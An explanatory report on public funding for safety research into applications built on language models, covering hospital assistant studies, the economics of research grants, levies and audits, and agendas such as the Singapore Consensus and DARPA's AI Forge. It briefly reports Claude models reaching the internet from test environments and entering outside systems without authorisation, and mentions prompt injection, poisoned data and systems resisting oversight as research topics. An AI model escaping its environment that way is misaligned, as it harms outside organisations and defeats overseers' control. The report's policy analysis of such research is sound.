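# Public funding for safety research on applications built on large language models

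## What is being funded, and why applications differ from models

Governments fund research into whether products built on large language models are safe once people and institutions use them. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. Most people use one only through an application, a product that puts the model to a particular use, such as a chatbot or a drafting tool inside a hospital's record system. The company that trained the model (the developer) is often a different organisation from the one that puts the application into use (the deployer), and much of what can go wrong comes from what the deployer adds. Researchers usually need a running product and the people who work with it to study those additions, but they can often study a model without either.

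### How a model becomes an application

A language model takes in text and generates a likely continuation, piece by piece. On its own, it has no access to a patient's file and keeps no record of yesterday's conversation. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own; they need further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk applies the same reasoning to agents, which are applications where the model takes steps by itself, such as browsing or sending email. Agents typically contain a general-purpose model, and the Service Desk considers them systems because they usually have some kind of interface.

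A hospital assistant that summarises patient notes illustrates the further components. In January 2024, Stanford Medicine began with a secure website where staff could put questions to several models. Staff had to copy and paste passages from the patient's chart, which discouraged use for long histories. The hospital then built ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A doctor opens a tab inside the patient's electronic record and picks the kinds of document and the time range to load. Software fetches the notes, laboratory results and medication orders. A routing program picks a model according to the length of the material, and cuts the record into chunks if it exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The model receives the doctor's question along with a system prompt, which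 is a set of standing instructions from the hospital. The answer appears in a chat window with buttons for approval and complaint. Before they get access, hospital staff must watch a training video, which stresses that they should verify what they read.

Other applications add memory of past conversations, filters that block certain requests or answers, and tools for searching the web or running code. The Stanford assistant is simpler, but its builders still had problems they could not have predicted from the model's test scores. In an early pilot at an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the generated summaries were usable. In a second pilot, which drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, one in eight was usable. Both pilots were small (the clinic's covered 29 patients), but the gap is wide. Shah and colleagues attribute the fix to better data retrieval and to instructions refined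 with the staff who would use the drafts.

Standard tests were less useful after launch. Stanford had chosen its models partly by their results on MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) organised around 121 medical tasks. When the team sorted the logs of real use, it found 849 clusters of medical tasks, and only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM. So the team measured errors in the summaries by checking their claims against the patient's record. Across 719 summaries from autumn 2025, it estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record) per summary. Half the summaries had one such error or none. In the pilot, the errors had mostly concerned the order of events, numerical values, and who had done what.

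### Faults that a test of the model misses

Many applications fetch documents and place them in front of the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This is meant to base answers on a trustworthy text, and it works only if the software fetches the right passage. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, built a small assistant of this kind on a European heart-disease guideline and asked it 100 times which drugs to give after bypass surgery to patients with no separate need for anticoagulants. With no earlier conversation, 5 of the 100 answers contained a hallucination. After ten earlier questions and answers on related topics, 40 did, and the rate stayed between 37% and 44% as the conversation grew to fifty exchanges. The model and the question were the same throughout, but the search software took the earlier conversation into account and had begun retrieving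 passages about a different procedure and about patients who did need anticoagulants.

The 40% is a rate of unsupported answers, and the rate of harmful ones is presumably lower. Another language model marked the answers and counted one as a hallucination when the fetched passages did not support it. In the example that Jung and colleagues print, the advice on lifelong aspirin is right both times, but the later answer adds a grade of recommendation that the passages do not contain. The model also received the long conversation, so some of the decline may have arisen in the model itself. Still, an evaluator who gave the model the correct page and asked the question once would have seen almost none of it.

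Commercial hospital tools have the same weakness. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study by Bodanki and colleagues of 706 summaries from a tool used in seven hospitals. On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that important facts were left out, but a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell which notes the tool skipped.

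Some application faults come from how the deployer worked around a limit of the model. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a tool at NYU Langone Health that ran on models from 2023, whose context windows were too short for a whole hospital stay. One model summarised each note, and a second merged these into daily summaries and then into lists of what had changed from day to day. The final draft, based on these summaries of summaries, frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in the notes directly, which removes the need for the workaround, so not every application fault should be treated as permanent.

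The person who reads the draft is also part of the application, and most official guidance treats that person as the most important part. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a content analysis of guidance on AI note-taking tools, found that the documents converge on the same safeguard, which is that the clinician checks the text and answers for it. In a study of such checking by Small and colleagues, junior doctors had ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to correct each account of the hospital stay. They were not told whether a colleague or the AI tool had written it. Senior doctors then compared the corrected versions in pairs and found the tool's versions more complete and about equal overall, but somewhat worse for invented or mistaken content. On that last measure, the human-written version was better in 52 of 200 comparisons and the tool's in 19, with no difference in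 the rest. Most of the gaps were slight. The study cannot show whether the junior doctors checked the tool's drafts less well, because those drafts may have contained more errors to begin with.

A more recent trial followed individual errors from draft to final record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on 58 discharge documents that a language model drafted and doctors then reviewed at a children's emergency department. The doctors edited 48 of the drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 additions that had no support in the chart, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly. A wrong expansion of a familiar abbreviation reads like ordinary medical prose, so it is harder to notice than an added diagnosis, which stands out to a doctor who knows the patient. The trial is valuable for its method, because a count of edits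 would have made the review look sound. It took place at a single centre, and none of the errors that reached the doctors' final records was rated as seriously consequential.

In ordinary practice nobody runs such a comparison, and clinicians decide for themselves how much to check. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less of it. This pattern could reflect automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for mistakes, or experienced users concentrating on the risky passages and skimming the rest. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

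A person checking an AI's output can notice an error and still let it through. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI summary in his general practice's files, entered around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis, recorded type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A health service representative said that a staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error. It could equally be called a fault in a workflow that made the uncorrected draft so easy to save, and no test of the model would show which description is right.

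A ten-week pilot at Stanford suggests that the design around a model can reduce risk as well as add to it. TechTarget reported that eleven hospital doctors received nightly drafts from a tool that wrote in several steps, with cross-checks and citations to the notes. The study found the drafts largely safe, and the doctors reported less burnout. With so few doctors, all at one hospital, the pilot provides little evidence about rare errors.

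### Model-focused and systems-focused research

The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a state body that tests advanced AI and funds research on its safety, excluded model-focused projects from its Systemic Safety Grants and accepted systems-focused ones. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the distinction with AI-generated misinformation. An eligible project might study how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content even while AI output often remains unreliable. Looking for ways to fine-tune a model (train it further) so that its output is more factual was out of scope.

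In the hospital example, a model-focused project would train the model to invent fewer diagnoses. A systems-focused project would study what the hospital should do given that the model will still invent some. One sample problem on the institute's list is close to this case. It covers how to classify and monitor reliance on medical and legal chatbots, and which tools might keep that reliance at a suitable level. The institute noted that earlier work had concentrated on benchmarks of what models can do, and that data on how people use them were scarce.

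Application-level safety research, which studies how a whole product behaves in its setting, falls between the institute's two categories and overlaps with both. "Systemic" in the British sense includes research on deployed products but also extends to financial markets, emergency services and the electricity supply. The systems-focused half of the misinformation example concerns the whole supply of digital content rather than any particular application. Fixing the search software in one hospital's assistant changes neither the model nor the wider system, so an applicant proposing this would probably have had to show that the same fault threatened many hospitals at once.

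### The funders and how the funding arose

Several kinds of public body pay for this work. Research councils, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), support mainly university researchers and select proposals by expert review. AI safety institutes are newer and closer to government, and they run tests themselves as well as funding others. Defence agencies, the best known being the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), pay for methods they expect armed forces to need. Sector ministries and their research arms come to the subject through the services they oversee. In England, the health ministry funds the National Institute for Health and Care Research, and Goldsmith, at that institute's biomedical research centre at Imperial, worked on a language-model system for drafting hospital discharge summaries. Such a ministry may never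 describe a project like this as AI safety, though the project answers some of the same questions.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, funders usually called this area "trustworthy AI". DARPA began a programme on explainable AI in 2017, the NSF and Amazon began a joint programme on fairness in 2019, and UKRI began one on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020. These funders mostly had in mind software that classified, predicted or steered, such as systems that sorted images and loan applications or drove a vehicle. Researchers could usually say in advance what a correct output would be.

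The National Science Foundation (NSF) published its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call on 27 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, with the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives a budget of $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year, each worth up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. It defines a "learning-enabled system" as any system with machine-learning components, so the call covered whole systems from the start. The NSF mainly argued that a fixed test set gives only limited assurance about a system that will meet untested conditions. Applicants had to define end-to-end safety precisely for their system, list the assumptions about its surroundings on which that safety depended, and validate their techniques. Those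 seeking the larger awards also had to experiment on an actual system, or the NSF would return their proposals unread.

Much of that reasoning fits the hospital assistant, but the exclusions fit it less well. The NSF would not fund work on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out work on prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in text the application reads so that the model follows them. The NSF accepted "reliability under human error" as a notion of safety, but it emphasized mathematical and engineering guarantees, and the awards reflected that. *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists the first eleven projects. Most concern robots, self-driving vehicles, power systems or the control methods behind them. Two deal with generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by the University of California, Los Angeles and the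 University of Illinois. None of the summaries mentions a study of people using a deployed chatbot.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models, and in May 2024 the institute acknowledged the limits of that focus. According to its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the risks of AI depend on the models and also "on the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". The institute invited researchers from any field to apply for the grants, and it brought in UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as partners. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

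## Making the case for public money

The companies that develop and deploy these applications could pay for this research themselves. They profit from the products and usually know them better than any university does. So an official who wants to fund a study with public money has to show that it would be useful, and also explain either why nobody else would pay for it or why it would be worth less if a company had paid.

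### Knowledge that competitors can use free

The standard argument for publicly funding research comes from two economists, Richard Nelson in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Arrow treated all research as the production of information and gave three reasons why firms in a free market would do too little of it. First, research is risky, and nobody will fully insure a firm against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, a firm captures only part of the value of a finding, since using it tends to reveal it. Third, a finding costs the same to produce however many firms use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes some who would benefit.

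Suppose a hospital group discovers, as Jung and colleagues did with their heart-disease assistant, that a long conversation can lead the search software to the wrong passages. The group could try to sell this finding to other hospitals. But as Arrow explained, buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. The first buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost. Patents help with some inventions, but they would hardly protect advice as short as "test the assistant after ten questions as well as after one".

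The argument for public money doesn't cover everything called safety research. Arrow expected the shortfall in private funding to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. Some work on applications, such as adjusting the standing instructions in a single hospital's assistant, is so specific that only one deployer can use it, and that deployer has a strong reason to pay for it. The argument is much stronger for test methods, incident records and product comparisons.

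In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of the 1959 paper but called it simplistic to explain public support for university research as a response to market failure. A market failure does not prove that a government ministry would do the job well. Universities have an advantage because their researchers are used to publishing what they find. Publication is desirable, according to Nelson's abstract, because the uses of basic research are unpredictable but often large. Arrow reported the view of the economist Charles Hitch that governments tend to avoid risky research and to centralise too much.

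### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study of how AI assistants in hospitals retrieve documents would cost £200,000. Its findings would save one large deployer £50,000 in corrections and complaints, and forty smaller deployers £20,000 each. The total saving would be £850,000, more than four times the cost. But no single firm would pay for the study, because even the large deployer would be spending £200,000 to save £50,000.

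The case for public money holds when the cost lies between the largest gain to any one firm and the sum of all the gains. If *C* is the cost and *bᵢ* is the gain to firm *i*, the condition is

max *bᵢ* < *C* < Σ *bᵢ*

which here is £50,000 < £200,000 < £850,000. Fairly modest changes can break it.

| Change to the example | Effect |
|---|---|
| The large deployer would save £250,000 | It would pay for the study itself, and a grant would only replace its money |
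| Only seven of the forty smaller deployers use the findings | Total savings fall to £190,000, less than the cost |
| The study has a one-in-five chance of a usable result | Expected savings are £170,000 |
| All forty-one deployers buy from one vendor | The vendor can fund the study by charging each customer about £4,900 more |
| Savings would build up evenly over two years, but the findings arrive after nineteen months | About £177,000 of savings is left |

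If the large deployer paid, it might keep the results to itself, and the others would lose their £800,000. A government could then pay for publication, which ought to cost much less than the study. The deployers could also split the cost without any vendor, at under £5,000 each. Deployers usually don't do this, because each one benefits whether or not it contributes. A handful of firms that know one another may still agree to it, so an official should find out whether anyone has tried.

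The last row of the table is a version of the common objection that research is too slow for products that change every month. Some findings do expire quickly. For example, the findings about the NYU Langone tool's workaround expired when newer models made the workaround unnecessary. But the lesson about long conversations should outlast many changes of model, because it applies to any assistant whose search software takes the earlier conversation into account. Funders can also make their decisions faster. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a timetable in which applicants to its Challenge Fund, which makes awards of £50,000 to £200,000, get a decision within about ten weeks. The study itself still takes time, and the objection seems right about proposals that would only measure the error rate of one version of one product.

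No official will have figures this exact. Arrow thought a government could at best estimate future returns from past ones, and he described even calculating the past returns as formidable. A field this young has few past returns to go on. The example is more useful for showing which guesses matter, and the most important one to question an applicant about is usually how many deployers will act on the findings.

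### Harm to people outside the contract

The example so far counts only savings to deployers, but some losses fall on people who never chose the product. The London man whose general practice held a false record of diabetes had no contract with the AI tool's supplier. Agents can harm people with even less connection to the product. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases arose in the developer's own tests rather than in ordinary use of a product, but the systems still belonged to outsiders.

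A deployer will tend to leave such losses out of its calculations unless the law or concern for its reputation makes it count them. Suppose that only five of the smaller deployers would use the retrieval study. Their savings would come to £150,000, which is less than the study costs. If the study would also spare patients harm worth £100,000, the total benefit would be £250,000, which is enough to justify the cost.

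Legal liability deals with the harm to outsiders, but it does much less about the problem that others can use the knowledge free. This weakens the critics' argument that grants are unnecessary because deployers would fund the research themselves if the law made them pay for the harm. If the law divided the patients' £100,000 equally among the six deployers, each would gain about £17,000 more from the study, but its total gain would still be far below the £200,000 cost. A regulator could instead order every deployer to investigate, but if all forty-one did so separately, they would spend £8.2 million to learn roughly what they could have learned from one shared study.

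Courts also need research findings before they can decide what a careful deployer would have done, and regulators need them before they can decide which tests to require. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better, and gave this as one reason for founding the institute. The same reasoning can become an excuse for commissioning studies indefinitely. Once researchers have identified a fault and a workable remedy, requiring the remedy will usually do more good than funding more research.

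### Findings from someone other than the seller

Customers can't easily check a vendor's claim that its error rate is low. The British government said in 2023 that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It concluded that the state should provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". This argument was about advanced models, but it is probably stronger for applications, because a hospital or a school is less able to check a vendor's figures than a national institute is to check a developer's.

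A charity, an insurer or a group of buyers could also commission a study independent of the seller, without public money. The state is not always neutral either. Governments promote AI, and a ministry that has just bought an assistant for its hospitals may not welcome a study that finds fault with it. The argument for independence therefore supports a funder separate from both the seller and the department that bought the product, which favours a research council over the ministry running the service.

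### The state as a deployer

An official doesn't need a theory of market failure to justify funding safety research on products that the state itself uses. If ten of the forty smaller deployers in the example were public hospitals, they would save £200,000 in total, and those savings alone would cover the cost of the study. Some public uses also have few other customers, and DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) makes this case for national security problems that "lack immediate commercial applications".

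This is the firmest of the arguments, since the official can check the savings against the state's own accounts, but it is also the narrowest, because it covers only applications that public bodies run or are about to buy. Even for these, a grant may be the wrong tool, because a large public buyer can require test results, or access for an outside tester, as a condition of purchase, and the vendor then bears at least some of the cost. A grant makes more sense when many public bodies use products from different vendors that all raise the same question.

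### The evidence on crowding out

Public money achieves little if it replaces money that companies would have spent anyway. Economists call this crowding out, and use the term crowding in when public money leads companies to spend more. They have measured both for decades, mostly for research and development (R&D) in general. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, an older survey of 35 years of this work, found the results "ambivalent" and criticised the design of the studies.

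More recent evidence is more favourable to public funding. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about twenty years of research and concludes that subsidies and tax credits increase total R&D spending. In one earlier survey it summarises, about 60% of studies found that public funding increased private R&D spending, while many of the rest found that it displaced private spending or had no clear effect. This count gives little indication of the size of the effect, and positive results may be easier to publish. A meta-analysis of 52 studies corrected for this bias. It rejected the hypothesis that public funding displaces private spending, but found that private spending responded only weakly. On that estimate, a pound of public money buys about a pound of extra research.

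Official British figures are higher. According to the UK government's *Private Sector R&D Investment Policies* (2025), each £1 of public R&D draws in between £0.41 and £0.74 of private R&D within the same year. The long-run range is £1.96 to £2.34, but it is derived from a leverage rate of 1.01 to 1.32, so it may include the original £1 of public money. The review also reports that companies in German collaboration schemes cut their own R&D spending, probably because the schemes gave them free resources.

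Nearly all of this concerns subsidies to firms, whereas safety grants go mostly to universities and non-profit bodies. Two studies in Fornaro's review are more relevant. In one, American university researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies after large cuts in federal funding. They patented more, apparently because they had turned to private funders, but other inventors cited those patents less. If safety researchers respond the same way, a cut in public money would change who can use the results as well as how much research there is. In the other study, public farm research centres in Brazil produced extra work on local soils and crops without displacing research elsewhere. The parallel is loose, but research on how an assistant behaves in a particular country's clinics is similarly local.

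Public funding can also displace other work by competing for researchers. A study of OECD countries, also cited in Fornaro's review, found that subsidies raised R&D spending more than R&D employment, which may mean that part of the money went into higher wages. Few people can do good safety research on language-model products, so a sudden increase in grants could push up salaries or draw researchers away from other safety work. A slower increase, with some of the money spent on training researchers, should reduce both effects.

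The usual measure, the change in a company's R&D spending after a grant, is a poor fit for safety research. A company that spends more may spend it on new features and do nothing for safety. If it spends less, it may simply have saved money by cancelling a test that the public study made unnecessary. The economic evidence is good enough to reject the claim that public money generally replaces private money, but the official still has to find out whether it would do so for a particular proposal.

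### Levies and company-paid audits

An official who accepts these arguments may still think that companies should pay for the research, since they make the profits. Companies can pay for research without choosing the researchers or controlling the results, and a levy is the most direct way to arrange this.

Britain's gambling levy is a recent model. Operators used to contribute voluntarily to organisations that worked on gambling harm. The main one, GambleAware, was criticised for depending on the industry's money, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre*. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* describes the mandatory levy that replaced the voluntary system in April 2025. Online operators and holders of software licences pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, and other licence holders pay less, down to 0.1%. The levy has raised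 just under £120 million in a year. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) receives 20% for research, and the rest goes mainly to prevention and treatment. UKRI expects its research programme's budget to average £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030.

The argument about industry influence on gambling research continued after the new levy. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reports a dispute over a UKRI call that allowed industry partnerships. One critic, Prochaska, said that even after UKRI clarified its wording, organisations with gambling money could still take part and might steer the research.

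A levy on AI would be harder to set up than one on gambling. Gambling operators hold licences, so the regulator knows who must pay and on what basis, but most deployers of language models have no such licence. It would be simpler to charge the few large developers, though many of the faults come from deployers, and the developers would probably pass on some of the cost. The sums needn't be large. Forty studies a year at £200,000 each would cost £8 million, or 0.1% of £8 billion in sales. But a levy only changes who pays. It wouldn't make the studies any better, and the funder would still have to ask whether each project would have happened anyway.

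Many people advocate taxes on AI companies, but mostly for reasons other than safety. Fortune (2026) describes several American proposals. Senator Ron Wyden would use some of the revenue from a new excise tax to help workers displaced by AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders would give Americans shares in three AI companies. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, want tax policy to promote safety, and they call companies' present investment in it "anemic". Tax relief for safety research would leave the choice of projects to the companies. One study in Fornaro's review found that Chinese firms responded to R&D tax incentives partly by relabelling other spending as R&D, and companies could relabel spending as safety research at least as easily.

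Companies can also pay outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Mascellino describes the accord's four layers for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models: internal controls on what the models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

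According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check against.

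Even a punctual audit of this sort would serve a different purpose from a research grant. The auditor assesses whether a developer's controls work and reports to that developer's board. The arrangement does not cover a hospital that builds an assistant on the developer's model and adds its own search software and instructions. A law could make audits compulsory, extend them to deployers and require publication. That would fix much of what is weak in the accord, particularly if someone other than the audited company chose the auditor. But auditors mostly apply existing tests, which somebody has to develop first. In the heart-disease example, an auditor who asked the assistant one question at a time would have passed it. Grants are suited to developing and validating better tests, while companies can reasonably pay for the routine checking that follows.

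### An additionality test

The AI Security Institute requires applicants to its Challenge Fund to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant will claim to meet this condition, so an official needs evidence from other sources. Five questions cover most of what the official needs to find out.

1. Who gains most from the findings? If one company would gain more than the study costs, it should pay, and the official should consider at most a contribution towards publication.
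2. Has anyone asked the beneficiaries to share the cost? A refusal from a trade body or the main vendor is better evidence than the applicant's opinion that they would refuse.
3. What would happen without the grant? The study might never take place, or it might happen a year later, on a smaller scale, or in private. The official should count only the difference that the grant makes. If the study would happen a year later anyway, the grant buys one year of savings.
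4. What would the researchers do instead? If they would leave equally useful safety work, the public gains little.
5. Which deployers will use the findings, and by when? Named organisations that have agreed to test the results count for more than a general plan to publish.

These answers lower the estimate in the invented example, where the applicants promise savings of £850,000. The official expects only half of that, £425,000, because many deployers will ignore the findings. The study has an even chance of producing a usable result, which reduces the expected savings to £212,500. There is also a 30% chance that a vendor would do the same study and publish it at about the same time, so the grant's contribution is worth about £149,000. That is less than the study's £200,000 cost, so the official should turn the proposal down as it stands.

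The applicants could return with written commitments from enough deployers to raise the expected share of the savings from a half to three-quarters. The same calculation then gives about £223,000, and the proposal passes. The margin is thin and depends on three guesses, so the official should write them down before making the award, while the study's outcome is still unknown.

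## Choosing the research agenda

After making the case for public money, an official still has to decide which research to fund. The study of document retrieval in hospital assistants could pass the additionality test, but so could studies of chatbots that flatter troubled users or agents that obey instructions hidden in an email, and the budget can't cover them all. Funders mostly choose in one of four ways: they ask experts for a list, start from a minister's goals, work from records of past failures, or announce a broad theme and let applicants propose the questions.

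### Experts, ministers, incidents and open calls

Experts know which problems look solvable and which ones somebody is already working on. But as a group they agree most easily by including everyone's topic, so the list keeps growing. Ranking the topics by importance doesn't settle what to fund either. In *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the security company Irregular's agenda for the whole field, many of the most important items are also among the hardest to carry out. An official who funded items in order of importance would fund many projects that fail, which makes sense only if the occasional success is valuable enough to justify the failures.

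A minister can tie research to a decision the government has to take, and can get several agencies to work on the same problems. FAS, an American science-policy organisation, wanted the White House science office and the NSF to name assurance and security as research priorities in national plans, with each agency explaining what it could contribute. But ministers and their concerns change, sometimes before a research team can finish a project.

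Incident reports keep a research agenda close to real harm and are hard to dispute, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed. A funder that relied on them would learn about the false diabetes diagnosis, because the patient received a puzzling invitation. It would probably never learn about the wrongly expanded abbreviations that doctors missed at the children's emergency department, which came to light only through the researchers' comparison.

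An open call draws on knowledge that people inside hospitals, courts and factories have and officials lack. It also lets a funder start before it understands the field well enough to list research priorities. But it tends to produce projects that don't add up to an answer and that leave gaps where nobody applied.

In practice funders mix these methods, and the order matters. Experts are likely to have more influence on the agenda if they are consulted before a minister has fixed its headings.

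### A common list from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came from a meeting of scientists that Singapore convened in April 2025, is the nearest thing to a shared international agenda. It divides the field into three areas: assessing risk to inform decisions about whether to develop or deploy a system; building systems that are trustworthy, secure and reliable; and controlling systems after deployment. These areas form successive layers of defence, so a later one may catch problems that an earlier one misses. For the heart-disease assistant, risk assessment would mean testing it in long conversations. Development would mean building search software that ignores irrelevant earlier parts of the conversation, and control would mean monitoring the answers in use and intervening when they depart from the guideline.

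TechNode Global reported in May 2025 that Singapore regarded the list as a living document and would use it as the basis for a ministerial roundtable on digital trust. The revision came in July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) explains that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. The contributors therefore made societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for failures and misuse, a separate fourth area.

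More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the revision. They include staff of the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, India's electronics and IT ministry, the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and a Chinese government research academy. No contributor came from a US government body. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the steering committee. Everyone took part as an individual, so their participation does not commit any government to spending money.

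Casper and Mindermann single out three priorities as critical after the past year's developments: the growing misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and ways to evaluate and control systems that resist oversight. These priorities mostly concern models, while a set of notes for policymakers gives more attention to applications. Two headings in those notes matter most for deployed products.

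On mental health and consumer protection, the contributors want ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's harmful beliefs. They also want trials of the mental-health effects of real products, with a cautious, gradual rollout modelled on clinical trials, and monitoring that identifies vulnerable users. On AI agents in the economy, they ask for defences against prompt injection, benchmarks whose results hold up in real use, and a way to identify agents so investigators can trace what each one did. A companion report discusses agents at greater length and sets out ten principles for managing their risks. It finds the practices for systems of several agents much less mature than some of the others.

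The list can help a funder find forgotten topics, but it offers little help in deciding what to leave out. It is most useful for that decision where Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that research is not the obstacle. On child abuse images and AI "nudification", they call the science comparatively mature and say the main need is for standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They add that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. This is a reason for officials to spend less on new detection research in that area and to press for the use of methods already available.

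### How AI Forge chose its problems

The American programme AI Forge began with an instruction from the White House. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK's institute. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House had therefore chosen the three research topics before anybody held a consultation.

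The consultation took place at a workshop in January 2026. According to DARPA, it brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on fifteen challenges, five under each heading. For each, the report poses a "driving question" and explains why present methods fall short. DARPA and the NSF published it on 1 June 2026 and promised to revise the list every six months.

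Interpretability means making the behaviour of an AI system understandable to people. One of its five challenges is to find, without access to the model's internals, the root cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions. The heart-disease assistant's failure was very similar. Other challenges are to trace why an agent took a particular sequence of actions and to generate explanations automatically without producing fluent but false ones. AI control is DARPA's name for techniques that make systems reliably carry out what people intend. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. Its challenges include poisoned training data, attackers who probe a system repeatedly and learn from its answers, and groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over one member.

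This last heading reverses the exclusion in the NSF's 2023 call. Attacks are now one of the main subjects of a programme the NSF helped design, and a study of prompt injection fits easily within it.

Universities became involved after the list was finished. DARPA asked them to describe their capabilities by 22 June, three weeks after publication. Each university could send only one response, approved by its vice-president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA received nearly 130. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), the letter from DARPA's programme manager that opened this stage, described projects worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year.

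A forum of universities, companies and government bodies guides the work, and a non-profit organisation, Riverside Research, administers it. According to GovSignals, the company whose website hosts the forum, university teams that get through the first stage present their proposals at a "Pitch Day". A Governing Council chooses among them, Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and the teams then demonstrate their results to the council.

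This method is strong because the future users of the research wrote the questions. A chief AI officer who helped to frame a problem in January is more likely to try the answer than one who reads about it in a journal. AI Forge has therefore done more than most programmes to make its findings likely to be used.

The companies' role is harder to judge because they are well placed to know which problems they are neglecting, but also have an interest in proposing problems that they would like somebody else to pay for. DARPA advertises this benefit, telling companies that the programme lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". The published report lists the agreed challenges but doesn't record who proposed each one or whether any company had already declined to fund it. Nobody outside the workshop can therefore test the agenda for additionality, meaning whether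 the research would have happened without public funding.

The consultation also left out nearly everyone who deploys language models for civilian use. Hospitals, schools and benefits offices would have asked about tired staff who accept a bad draft, or about members of the public who don't know that a chatbot can be wrong. The choice of problems reflects military and intelligence needs, as one would expect given who was consulted. NSF says that the programme will benefit "ultimately, all Americans", and better tools for tracing failures would help hospitals too.

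The list has since changed. In late August 2026, DARPA's forum page still showed fifteen challenges in three areas, and the first round had closed. DARPA's programme page still named only those three areas on 24 October. By 25 November, GovSignals was showing a second-round list of nine challenges in four areas, although the site still listed a schedule as due on 23 October. The fourth area is assurance, which the programme describes as verifying difficult AI results and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

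| Area | June 2026 list | Second-round list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

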